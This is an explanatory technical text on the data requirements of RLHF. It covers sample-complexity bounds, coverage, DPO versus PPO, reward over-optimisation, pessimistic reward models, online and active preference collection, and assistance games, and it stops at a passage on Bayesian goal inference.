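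Developers almost never ask 97 people about the same pair (HelpSteer3 collected three to five votes per pair). They rely instead on the reward model to combine evidence from many different pairs, which works only if those pairs have features in common.

### Many weights to estimate at once

Zhu and colleagues worked out how much data this takes in a simplified setting. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, which could come from a language model with its last layer removed. They also assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with one set of true weights $\theta^*$. Leaving out a small correction term, the weights $\hat\theta$ that best fit $n$ comparisons satisfy

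$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{m}+e^{-m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted score gaps for pairs in the dataset, $m$ is a limit on the size of the rewards, and $C$ is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features takes about twice as many.

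The number of comparisons needed grows with $d$ because errors in the estimated weights add up. Suppose a basket's score depends on ten ingredients. One comparison can vary several ingredients and help estimate several weights, but the score sums all ten weights and their errors. If the errors are independent, estimating the score as accurately as a single weight takes about ten times as many comparisons.

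The range of rewards matters because $\gamma$ equals $p(1-p)$ for a score gap of $m$. If people pick one basket 95% of the time, it is clearly better, but their choices would look nearly the same whether the gap was 3 points or 4. In the bound, raising $m$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 19, which may exaggerate the problem. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) derives a bound that grows more slowly with the corresponding quantity, and argues that some growth is unavoidable when the aim is to maximise the reward itself rather than the probability of winning a comparison.

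Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For the hardest problems in their setting, no method's loss of reward can shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$. But we can't use the bound to predict how many comparisons a system like InstructGPT needs, because InstructGPT's developers trained the features along with the weights, and the useful number of dimensions may be much smaller than the size of the network's last layer.

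### Good outputs that the data lack

The bound on prediction error applies to pairs like those in the dataset. The best output may not resemble any output in the dataset, particularly if the reference model rarely produces it.

Suppose the ideal basket has probability 0.001 under the reference model, and developers draw both baskets in each pair from that model. About one pair in 500 then contains the ideal basket. A dataset of 1,000 pairs has a 14% chance of not containing it. Collecting 97 comparisons that include it takes about 48,500 pairs, and those 97 would probably compare it with many different baskets.

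Coverage measures how well a dataset represents the outputs that a policy would produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use the largest ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\;\le\; C$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution the dataset's outputs came from, and a small $C$ means good coverage. A policy that always delivers the ideal basket has a ratio of 1,000.

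The coverage needed depends on how strongly the objective favours the best output. Suppose the ideal basket scores 0.4 more than every other basket and $\beta=0.1$. The best policy then delivers it 5% of the time, which is 52 times as often as the reference model. If the ideal basket scores 1 point more, the best policy delivers it 96% of the time, or 957 times as often. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes earlier results showing that, in the worst case, any learner starting from the reference model needs roughly as many samples as this ratio, even if it collects new comparisons during training, because it may otherwise never see the best output.

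### Why DPO needs broader coverage

Song and colleagues compare DPO with training a reward model and then running PPO. Both can use the same human comparisons, but only PPO generates new outputs during training.

Say the reference model produces the wheat basket and the gluten-free basket equally often and never produces forty bags of sugar. People choose the wheat basket over the gluten-free one 60% of the time. With $\beta=1$, a policy that delivers the wheat basket 60% of the time and the gluten-free basket 40% of the time fits these choices perfectly. So does a policy that delivers the wheat basket 30% of the time, the gluten-free basket 20% of the time and forty bags of sugar 50% of the time. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the two baskets' probabilities, which is the same for both policies.

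PPO would generate the bags of sugar during training and incur an infinite penalty for leaving the reference model. In DPO, the penalty affects only outputs in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can still fail this way even if the scores implied by its policy are almost exactly right on everything the reference model produces.

They conclude that DPO needs global coverage, which means the ratio stays below $C$ for every possible policy. PPO needs the ratio to stay below $C$ only for policies within a certain divergence of the reference model, as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. The theorem shows that DPO can go wrong without global coverage, but not that it usually does. Real language models give every text a nonzero probability, so global coverage technically holds for them, but with an astronomically large $C$.

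The weaker condition can also be hard to meet. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the theorem requires the data to cover policies with a divergence of up to 20. A policy that always delivers the one-in-a-thousand basket has a divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9, so the data still have to cover it. Sampling from the policy prevents it from drifting towards absurd outputs, but provides no information about whether people would like a basket that nobody has compared.

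Song and colleagues used the result to build HyPO, a hybrid method that extends DPO with a penalty on newly generated, unlabelled outputs. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, it raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. PPO had a higher win rate in earlier work with the same setup, but HyPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

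Generalisation can fill some gaps in coverage. If people have compared baskets with and without gluten, and others with and without strawberries, a reward model can score a gluten-free strawberry basket that nobody has seen. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, show that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the difference between any two candidate outputs must be a combination of differences that occur in the dataset. Otherwise no number of comparisons can guarantee the right choice. A dataset whose baskets all contain wheat fails this condition if a candidate basket is gluten-free.

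### Over-optimisation

Sparse data do more damage once training starts optimising for high scores, because optimisation tends to select outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every policy would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against those.

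The small models' scores kept rising during optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, the gain in the gold score followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\quad\text{for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning}$$

Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the amount of data, and differ between the two methods. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, for example, the gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 outputs, and is back to zero at a divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed that it held at $n=60{,}000$.

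More comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training once on four times as much data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data didn't help. The 2,000-comparison threshold may be specific to these models. Aouad and colleagues used newer models and fitted a smooth curve, without a threshold, from 600 comparisons upwards.

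Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for output length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Developers usually respond by limiting the policy's divergence, but the right limit depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that this limit should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would roughly double the allowed divergence, though their theory ignores generalisation. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. They caution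 that this could depend on their training settings.

### Distrusting scores that have little evidence

A pessimistic reward model gives lower scores to outputs about which the data contain little evidence. Suppose an odd basket appears in only one comparison and wins by luck. The best fit to the data gives it the highest score allowed, so a policy that maximises this score will deliver it to everyone. More comparisons between the other baskets won't correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible outputs in which ordinary fitting loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however large the dataset is. In the same example, a pessimistic policy, which maximises the lowest reward consistent with the data, has a loss that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

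Their method needs an explicit range of plausible weights, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use adversarial training instead. Starting from an ordinary reward model, their method, PET, repeatedly generates a batch of outputs for each prompt, ranks them with the reward model, and lowers the top output's score relative to that of a typical output from the reference policy. A second term in the loss keeps the reward model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons. Outputs therefore tend to keep a high score only if the data strongly support it.

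They tested PET on Reddit summaries, using models with about a billion parameters and another language model as the judge. These are the win rates against human-written summaries after PPO training:

| Reward model | With a divergence penalty | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, while the pessimistic one produced a good policy. But when the ordinary model was used with a penalty, the pessimistic one beat it by only 0.6 percentage points. PET also raised the win rate of best-of-64 selection from 32.0% to 39.2%. Pessimism can therefore stop a policy from relying on scores that little evidence supports. But it doesn't add evidence, so a good output that nobody has compared may score too low.

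### Separate groups of users

All these counts assume that people want the same thing. Suppose a group that makes up 5% of labellers has its own 60/40 preference between two baskets. A dataset needs about 1,940 comparisons of that pair to include 97 from the group, and it has to record who made each choice.

Collecting 97 comparisons for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten dietary requirements would take about 99,000 comparisons for a single pair of baskets. Far fewer are needed when users' preferences share structure. With 1,000 users and 1,000 features, fitting a separate reward model for each user means estimating a million weights. If ten combinations of those features account for everyone's preferences, there are only 20,000 weights, with 10,000 defining the combinations and ten for each user. If the data requirement grows in proportion to the number of weights, as in the bound above,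 sharing cuts it by a factor of 50, provided that the users are varied enough to reveal the combinations, as Kang's theorem requires.

### When far fewer comparisons are enough

A system that only has to pick the best output doesn't need accurate scores. If people choose the better of two baskets 90% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong 0.9% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong 0.03% of the time. With a 60/40 preference, those figures are 32% and 25%. In both cases, the chance of error eventually falls exponentially with the number of answers, but the 60/40 preference needs about 25 times as many answers for the same reduction.

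Chen and Tan prove a general version of this. For a fixed problem with one best output per prompt, their algorithm's expected loss of reward shrinks like $e^{-cn/H}$, where $c$ is a constant and $H$ measures how hard the problem is, based on the gaps between the best output and the others. They also show that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $n/H$. The slower $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate still describes the hardest problem for each dataset size, because the gaps in that problem get smaller as the dataset grows.

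*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) extends the fast rate beyond weighted sums of features. The number of comparisons offline RLHF needs to reach an expected loss of $\varepsilon$ grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Cutting the loss from 1% to 0.01% then takes about twice as many comparisons. Under earlier guarantees, where the number grows with $1/\varepsilon$, it would take 100 times as many. Those guarantees are for learning every probability in the ideal regularised policy, while Kang judges only the response that the reward model ranks first.

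Like Kang's theorem on personalisation, this result assumes a fixed margin between the best response and all others, which is a strong assumption for language. The best answer to a question usually has a paraphrase that is almost as good, so the margin is close to zero. Choosing the paraphrase does little harm, though, and a weaker condition may be enough. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies learning from rewards rather than preferences, allows small margins as long as they are uncommon. Under that condition, decisions still improve faster with more data than the estimates they are based on, though not necessarily exponentially.

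The measured curves for language models look more like the slow case. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the gains were still growing slowly at 300,000 comparisons, even though the labels contained no random error. With an exponential rate, the gains would have leveled off once the reward models had learned to pick the best responses. Small reward models may have been unable to represent the large model's preferences exactly, which would also violate Kang's assumptions.

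Clear preferences don't make up for poor coverage either. By the standard-error formula, about nine comparisons are enough to detect a 90/10 preference. But if the better basket has probability 0.001 under the reference model, a dataset needs about 4,500 pairs to contain it nine times.

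## How much data is saved by collecting comparisons while the model trains?

A fixed dataset rarely contains the best basket if the reference model rarely produces it. Online RLHF instead takes its pairs from the current policy. The policy generates two baskets for a prompt, and a person picks one. Training then updates the reward model and shifts the policy towards baskets that score well, and the next pair comes from the updated policy.

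Suppose early comparisons show that people like gluten-free flour and oat milk. The ideal basket contains both, so training on them raises how often the policy delivers that basket from 0.1% to 5%. About one pair in ten then contains the ideal basket, so getting 97 comparisons that include it takes about 1,000 pairs instead of 48,500.

Collecting comparisons during training also helps correct the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates baskets with forty bags of sugar, the policy starts to deliver them, and people reject them in the next comparisons. With a fixed dataset, nobody sees those baskets until training is over.

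Developers can update the policy periodically (after thousands of comparisons) or continuously (after every few dozen). They can ask people to compare two random outputs, or they can use active query selection, where they generate many outputs and ask about the pair they expect to improve the reward model most.

### The same labels, used on fresh outputs

Part of the benefit of online training requires no new human judgements. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on the same labelled pairs. Offline training fitted the policy directly to those pairs. Online training first fitted a preference model to them, then used it to judge new outputs from the current policy. Both used IPO, a loss related to DPO. A model with 11 billion parameters, instead of people, labelled the pairs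 and judged the results. The policy and the preference model had 770 million parameters each.

Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same divergence from the starting model. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

To test whether better coverage explained online training's advantage, the researchers saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy learned from the same outputs and labels as the online one, yet on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Shuffling hurt performance only when it was heavy. The policy seems to learn better from outputs it is likely to produce at that point in training. On Chat Arena, however,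 the shuffled data closed most of the gap between offline and online training.

Better outputs didn't help offline training either. When both outputs in each pair came from the finished online policy, training barely improved on the starting model. It worked better when at least one output came from the starting model.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether offline policies were worse than online ones at judging outputs. The offline policies picked the preferred output 60–70% of the time, while the online policies did so less than half the time but still wrote better answers. Offline training had made the preferred outputs less likely, but it still reduced the loss because it made the rejected outputs even less likely. The offline policies' own answers improved at first, but less directly than in online training, which keeps shifting probability towards better answers.

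Changing the loss to plain imitation of the winning output still left a gap between online and offline training on most datasets, although the shuffled data then worked about as well as online training. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

These models were small by today's standards, and online training used more computation. Both methods started from the same number of labels, so the experiment shows that online training gets better results from the same number, but not how many fewer labels it would need to match the other method.

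### Asking about the pair that divides the reward model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report from March 2026, measured the saving in labels. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, each with one comparison, and tried four methods:

- Offline RLHF collects all the comparisons on the starting model's answers, then trains the reward model and the policy.
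- Periodic RLHF stops after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, retrains both models from scratch on everything collected so far, and continues with the new policy's answers.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch of 64.
- Information-directed exploration also updates after every batch, and chooses which answers to compare.

In the last two methods, the policy generates sixteen answers to each prompt. Online RLHF selects two of them at random for comparison. Information-directed exploration uses a reward model with 100 extra heads, small networks that each add their own correction to the main score. Every head starts from different random weights and includes a random part that never changes, so the heads' predictions tend to differ until training on data brings them closer. For each possible pair of answers, the system computes each head's estimate of the probability that one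 answer beats the other, and it selects the pair for which these estimates vary most.

Suppose all 100 heads give the wheat basket a 50% chance of beating the gluten-free one. The variance is zero, so the system doesn't request a comparison. For another pair, half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average is again 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and either answer would be strong evidence against half the heads. A method that used only the average probability would treat the two pairs alike.

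The report illustrates this with a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small constant $\varepsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. For an answer $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy moves in the direction

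$$\Big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

while a penalty holds it near a running average of its own recent parameters. If the reward model gives $y$ a 60% chance of winning, then without the nudge the policy raises the probability of $y$ with a strength of 0.10 and lowers that of $y'$ with the same strength. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the strengths become 0.11 and 0.09, so the pair as a whole gets a slight push upwards. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

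All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF. Information-directed exploration did best, needing fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. This is more than a tenfold reduction in data, compared with the two- to fivefold reduction that the report attributes to earlier work.

The report also projects a 1,000-fold saving at one million choices, which nobody has measured. It fits each method's win rate to the curve

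$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that method, and then extends the curves. The offline curve has to reach one billion choices, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. For the saving to grow from 10 times to 1,000, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If it were 1.8 times as large, the projected saving would be about 230 times, and with equal values it would stay at 10.

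A large saving in labels can also correspond to a small improvement in quality. Aouad and colleagues found that quality eventually improves so slowly with more offline comparisons that matching a slightly better policy can take a very large number of them.

The measured tenfold saving is the stronger result, but it comes from simulated choices. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all the choices and scored the final policies. The simulation included randomness by drawing each choice from Bradley–Terry probabilities, but it didn't include people with different goals or raters who get tired.

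Online and offline RLHF differed in more than the timing of the labels. Online RLHF trained its policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen answers, while offline RLHF trained its policy on random pairs, so some of the gain could come from that difference. The researchers developed all four methods by trial and error, and they say they don't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

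### Reaching answers the model rarely writes

Choosing among sixteen answers helps only if a good one is among them. A policy that delivers the ideal basket once in a thousand times will include it in about 1.6% of such sets. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO, which simply compares the current policy's own outputs, can fail for this reason. They construct a case with two possible outputs in which, with constant probability, it stays well short of the best policy for as many as

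$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

comparisons. At $\beta=0.05$ this is only about six comparisons, but at $\beta=0.01$ it is about 134,000. The problem therefore concerns weak penalties, where the best policy is far from the reference model.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

In each pair, one output comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference model. Minimising the extra term makes the reference model's outputs less likely, so the policy produces other outputs until comparisons show those are worse. If the reference model nearly always delivers baskets with wheat, XPO pushes the policy towards baskets without wheat before anyone has said they are good.

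The number of comparisons that XPO needs depends on how well the best possible dataset would cover the policies it might learn, not on how well the reference model covers them. With two baskets, a dataset with equal numbers of each never has a coverage ratio above 2, even if the reference model almost never produces one of them. With 1,000 unrelated baskets, even the best dataset has a ratio of 1,000 for some policy, so the search is long even with exploration.

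The experiment was less decisive than the theory. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using another model to supply the preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers with those of a fixed model, XPO scored 29.4 and iterative DPO scored 27.3. The researchers warn that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, which is more than the gap between the two methods.

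They also compared XPO with the final model from RLHF Workflow, an online pipeline that Dong and colleagues published in 2024, which generates eight answers per prompt and pairs the best with the worst. The RLHF Workflow model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7) and lower on Arena-Hard (23.1 against XPO's 27.2). XPO used a quarter as many generated answers, but that doesn't mean it would need only a quarter as many human choices.

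XPO's extra term doesn't track which differences people have already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a bonus that does. Their method, DEPO, describes the difference between two outputs by a vector $\psi$ and computes

$$b=\gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^{\top}$$

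where the sum runs over past comparisons and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and 99 past pairs differed by one unit in price and not at all in gluten. A new pair that differs by one unit in price gets a bonus of $0.1\gamma$, and one that differs by one unit in gluten gets $\gamma$, ten times as much. DEPO thus encourages the policy to explore differences about which the data contain little evidence.

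After three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter model, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. On held-out prompts similar to the training prompts, DEPO's win rate against the starting model was 74.1%, compared with 72.9% for XPO and 72.5% for DPO. The paper doesn't report a saving in labels, because every method ran for the same number of rounds. After two rounds, DEPO's win rate was 68.9%, below DPO's 72.5% after three, so if the rounds were equal in size, exploration saved less than a third of the labels by this measure.

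DEPO's results also cast doubt on XPO's method of pairing an output from the previous policy with one from the reference model. On another set of prompts, drawing both outputs from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5%, compared with 91.7% for the mixed pairs. The average reward differed more, at 0.21 against −2.63. The mixed pairs may have been too easy for the policy to learn much from.

### Skipping prompts the reward model can handle

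All these methods require a label for every prompt, even when the reward model could already predict it. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses 20 heads to decide which prompts need a labeller. The policy generates 20 answers to each prompt, and each head votes for the one it scores highest. The entropy of the vote is zero if all the heads choose the same answer and 0.69 if they split evenly between two.

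AERO divides each batch into high-entropy and low-entropy prompts. It sends the high-entropy prompts to the labeller and labels the rest itself, using the average prediction of its heads. The policy learns from both kinds of label, but the reward model learns only from the labeller's, so it doesn't train on its own predictions.

These are the final results on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. SEA is an earlier method that also uses an ensemble and some labels it generates itself. COPO gives a bonus to novel answers.

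| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 12.9 (64,000 labels) | 8.8 (64,000) | 40.5 (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.5 (64,000) | 11.1 (64,000) | 38.9 (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2 (45,300) | 11.5 (45,300) | 44.4 (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3 (31,500) | 11.7 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO matched or beat SEA with 30–40% fewer labels and beat online DPO with less than half as many. Part of the saving came from choosing which prompts to label. Sending the same share of prompts to the labeller at random gave worse results at every label budget.

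The saving over online DPO looks larger when comparing how many labels each method needs to reach the same score. On the Qwen model, AERO reached 13.6 with 6,800 labels, a higher score than online DPO reached with 64,000. But this result comes from a single run, and the saving depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, after an adjustment for style, the final 8-billion-parameter AERO model scored 17.2, compared with 17.0 for the initial model and 17.7 for online DPO. These differences are within the margin of error.

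The labeller here was a reward model that always gave the same label to the same pair. In a separate check, AERO's own labels matched the reward model's only 76.4% of the time, so the saving means training the policy on many wrong labels.

### The cost of keeping raters in the loop

Computation is a small part of the cost if the labels come from people. Over three runs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 labels, while online DPO used 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels. Each extra GPU-hour saved about 1,200 labels, which would cost almost $1,700 at the low estimate of $1.40 in wages per choice for Community Alignment. Larger models need more computation for every answer, but computation could increase a lot before it cost as much as the raters.

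The wait for labels is harder to avoid. No people were labeling during these experiments, so every label arrived almost at once. If a comparison takes a person three minutes, 200,000 comparisons take 10,000 hours of work and 20,000 take 1,000 hours. But if the model updates after every 64 comparisons, the 20,000 are split into 313 batches, and each batch must be labeled before the next one starts. With 64 raters always ready, that takes at least 16 hours. If each batch takes half a day to come back, it takes about five months.

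Periodic updates need far fewer pauses. At the interval Asghari and colleagues used, collecting 200,000 choices involves only seven updates. However, the first update comes after 25,600 choices, and information-directed exploration had already matched the full offline result by then. A developer could also keep training while raters work on the last few batches. Light shuffling did no harm in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, which suggests that slightly outdated comparisons would still be useful.

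Continuous updating also brings back the problems with bugs and careless labellers that led Ziegler and colleagues to suggest working in batches. And the comparisons may be less useful for later projects. When Tang and colleagues reused an online run's data to train a second policy from the same starting point, most of the advantage disappeared. They fitted the policy directly to the data, though, and a reward model trained on such comparisons might preserve more of the advantage.

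Many teams already have a preference dataset, and hybrid methods start from it before collecting new comparisons. In 2025, Bose and colleagues proposed one such method, hybrid preference optimisation, and proved that combining offline preferences with online exploration speeds up learning. XPO's guarantee also holds when a developer adds comparisons of the reference model's outputs. But Xie and colleagues point out that hybrid methods without deliberate exploration still need a starting model that sometimes produces good outputs.

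An old dataset could at least replace the first stage of online training, when a new reward model has had too little training to choose useful questions. In AERO, this stage covers the first 1,024 prompts, all of which go to the labeller. The tenfold saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* is for a reward model that had not been trained on any earlier comparisons, so a team with a good dataset may save less.

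### One reward for everyone

All the methods above learn a single score for each output, $r(x,y)$, and reduce the number of labels needed to estimate it. If six people in ten prefer the wheat basket and the other four can't eat it, information-directed exploration requests labels until its heads all predict that the wheat basket wins 60% of the time. It then stops because the variance between their predictions is close to zero. This is the right time to stop when estimating a shared reward, but the system still has not identified that there are two groups, or which users belong to each.

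AERO may discard the comparison. It drops pairs for which its heads typically predict a probability near 50%, roughly between 29% and 71%, on the grounds that more data wouldn't resolve them. A preference of 60% falls within that range. Knowing who made each choice would resolve this comparison, but AERO's reward model doesn't take the user as an input.

Active query selection can also work for a reward model that takes information about the user as an input. In tests of VPL, it halved the number of answers a new user had to give. VPL chose questions to learn about the user, whereas the methods above choose them to learn about the responses being compared.

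## How can an assistant learn one user's goals during the interaction?

Long before VPL, roboticists used active query selection to teach robots how a particular person wants a task done. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a simulated self-driving car. Most passengers would struggle to demonstrate or score an aggressive manoeuvre, but they can watch two simulated drives and pick the better one.

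In this line of work, the reward is a weighted sum of features, like the delivery robot's hand-written reward. The designer chooses the features of a drive that might matter, such as speed and distance from other cars, and the robot learns the passenger's weights, $\mathbf{w}$. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe how the robot chooses its questions. Each question slices the space of possible weights in two, and the answer shows which piece her weights are probably in. The robot looks for a pair of drives, $A$ and $B$, that will remove a lot of the space whichever one she picks:

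$$\max_{A,B}\;\min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[1-P(A\succ B\mid \mathbf{w})\big],\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[1-P(B\succ A\mid \mathbf{w})\big]\Big\}$$

If the robot already assigns a 95% probability to her picking $A$, then that answer removes only 5% of the space. If it assigns both answers equal probability, either one removes half.

Taken literally, this formula gives the highest possible value, 0.5, to a pair of identical drives, because every passenger picks each of them half the time. Yet the robot learns nothing from the answer. Later methods avoid this problem by choosing the question that should reduce the robot's uncertainty most.

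Sadigh and colleagues found that their robot approached the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new drives to ask about. But the passenger has to wait while the robot works out the best next question. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore prepare ten questions at once. The ten most informative questions tend to be near-duplicates, so one of their methods starts with 200 good candidates, finds the two most alike, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left.

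They prove that, apart from approximation errors, this removes at least $1-\varepsilon$ of what the best possible strategy would remove, using $b\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many questions, where $b$ is the batch size. If the best strategy asks 20 questions, guaranteeing 90% of its result takes 46 questions when the robot asks them one at a time and 460 when it asks them in batches of ten. The proof assumes the worst case, in which nine questions in every batch of ten teach the robot nothing, so the real number should be much lower than 460.

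### How far twenty answers go

Suppose a robot has a list of possible goals and asks yes-or-no questions that each split the remaining goals evenly. Twenty error-free answers can then pick out one goal from $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. The robot has to choose its questions well, because asking about one goal at a time would take about half a million questions on average.

Real people make mistakes. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so the robot needs at least $20/0.53$, or about 38 answers. If four in ten are wrong, it needs at least about 690. These are lower limits, and simple schemes need more answers. If the robot asks each of the twenty questions three times and takes the majority answer, it uses 60 answers and, with one in ten wrong, still ends up with the wrong goal 43% of the time.

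The same arithmetic applies to feature weights, except that the answers narrow ranges of values instead of a list. Twenty perfect answers can shrink the space of possible weights to about a millionth of its volume. With four features, that narrows each weight's range to 1/32 of its width, because $32^4$ is about a million. With 1,000 features, the same twenty answers narrow each range by only 1.4%, and narrowing each to 1/32 would take about 5,000 answers.

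This probably explains much of the difference between these robots and the simulated ones of Christiano and colleagues, who also collected comparisons during training but needed 700 per task. Their neural network had far more than four numbers to learn. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call preference-based learning "very inefficient" because it tries to learn a complicated function from answers with only two possible values. They combine comparisons with demonstrations, which contain more information.

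### Someone has to write the list

Twenty answers are enough to identify a user's goal only if a designer has already listed the requirements to ask about. For example, twenty yes-or-no requirements for a cake (gluten, dairy, strawberries and so on) define about a million possible goals, and the robot can find the user's goal by asking about each requirement. But if nuts aren't among the twenty, a user with a nut allergy will answer every question truthfully and the robot will settle on a goal that ignores nuts, even if it repeats the questions.

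In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues describe the same trade-off for robots that learn from demonstrations. Some methods need a designer to define features in advance, while others assume less about the reward but need a huge amount of data.

The narrowness that Ma and colleagues attribute to online methods comes from the hand-picked list of reward features, not from asking questions during use. A reward with four such features would be just as narrow if its designer fitted it to an existing dataset.

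### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model in which a human and a machine share one goal that only the human knows. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, start from a version that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has the following parts:

- a set of states, such as the possible contents of a shopping basket
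- actions for the human and actions for the robot, which can include asking and answering questions
- a rule for how actions change the state
- the human's goal $g$, which the robot can't see
- a reward $r(s,g)$, which both of them receive

The robot and the human share the reward, so the robot does well only if the human gets what she wants. This can give it a reason to ask which basket she wants. Suppose the right basket is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth nothing, and interrupting her with a question loses 1 point. If the robot estimates a 60% chance that she wants the wheat basket, delivering it immediately earns 6 points on average, and asking first earns 9. If it estimates a 95% chance, delivering immediately earns 9.5, so it shouldn't ask. The robot should ask whenever its estimate for the most likely basket is below 90%.

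An assistant trained with ordinary RLHF doesn't have this calculation built in. It learns to ask questions only if asking tends to score well during training.

### Updating beliefs about a goal

To be 60% or 95% sure of anything, the robot has to turn what the user does into probabilities. The standard way is Bayes' rule. If $u$ is something the user says and $G$ is the set of goals under consideration, then

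$$P(g\mid u)=\frac{P(u\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'\in G}P(u\mid g')\,P(g')}$$

$P(g)$ is the probability the robot assigned to the goal before she spoke. $P(u\mid g)$, the likelihood, is how probable her words would be if that were her goal.

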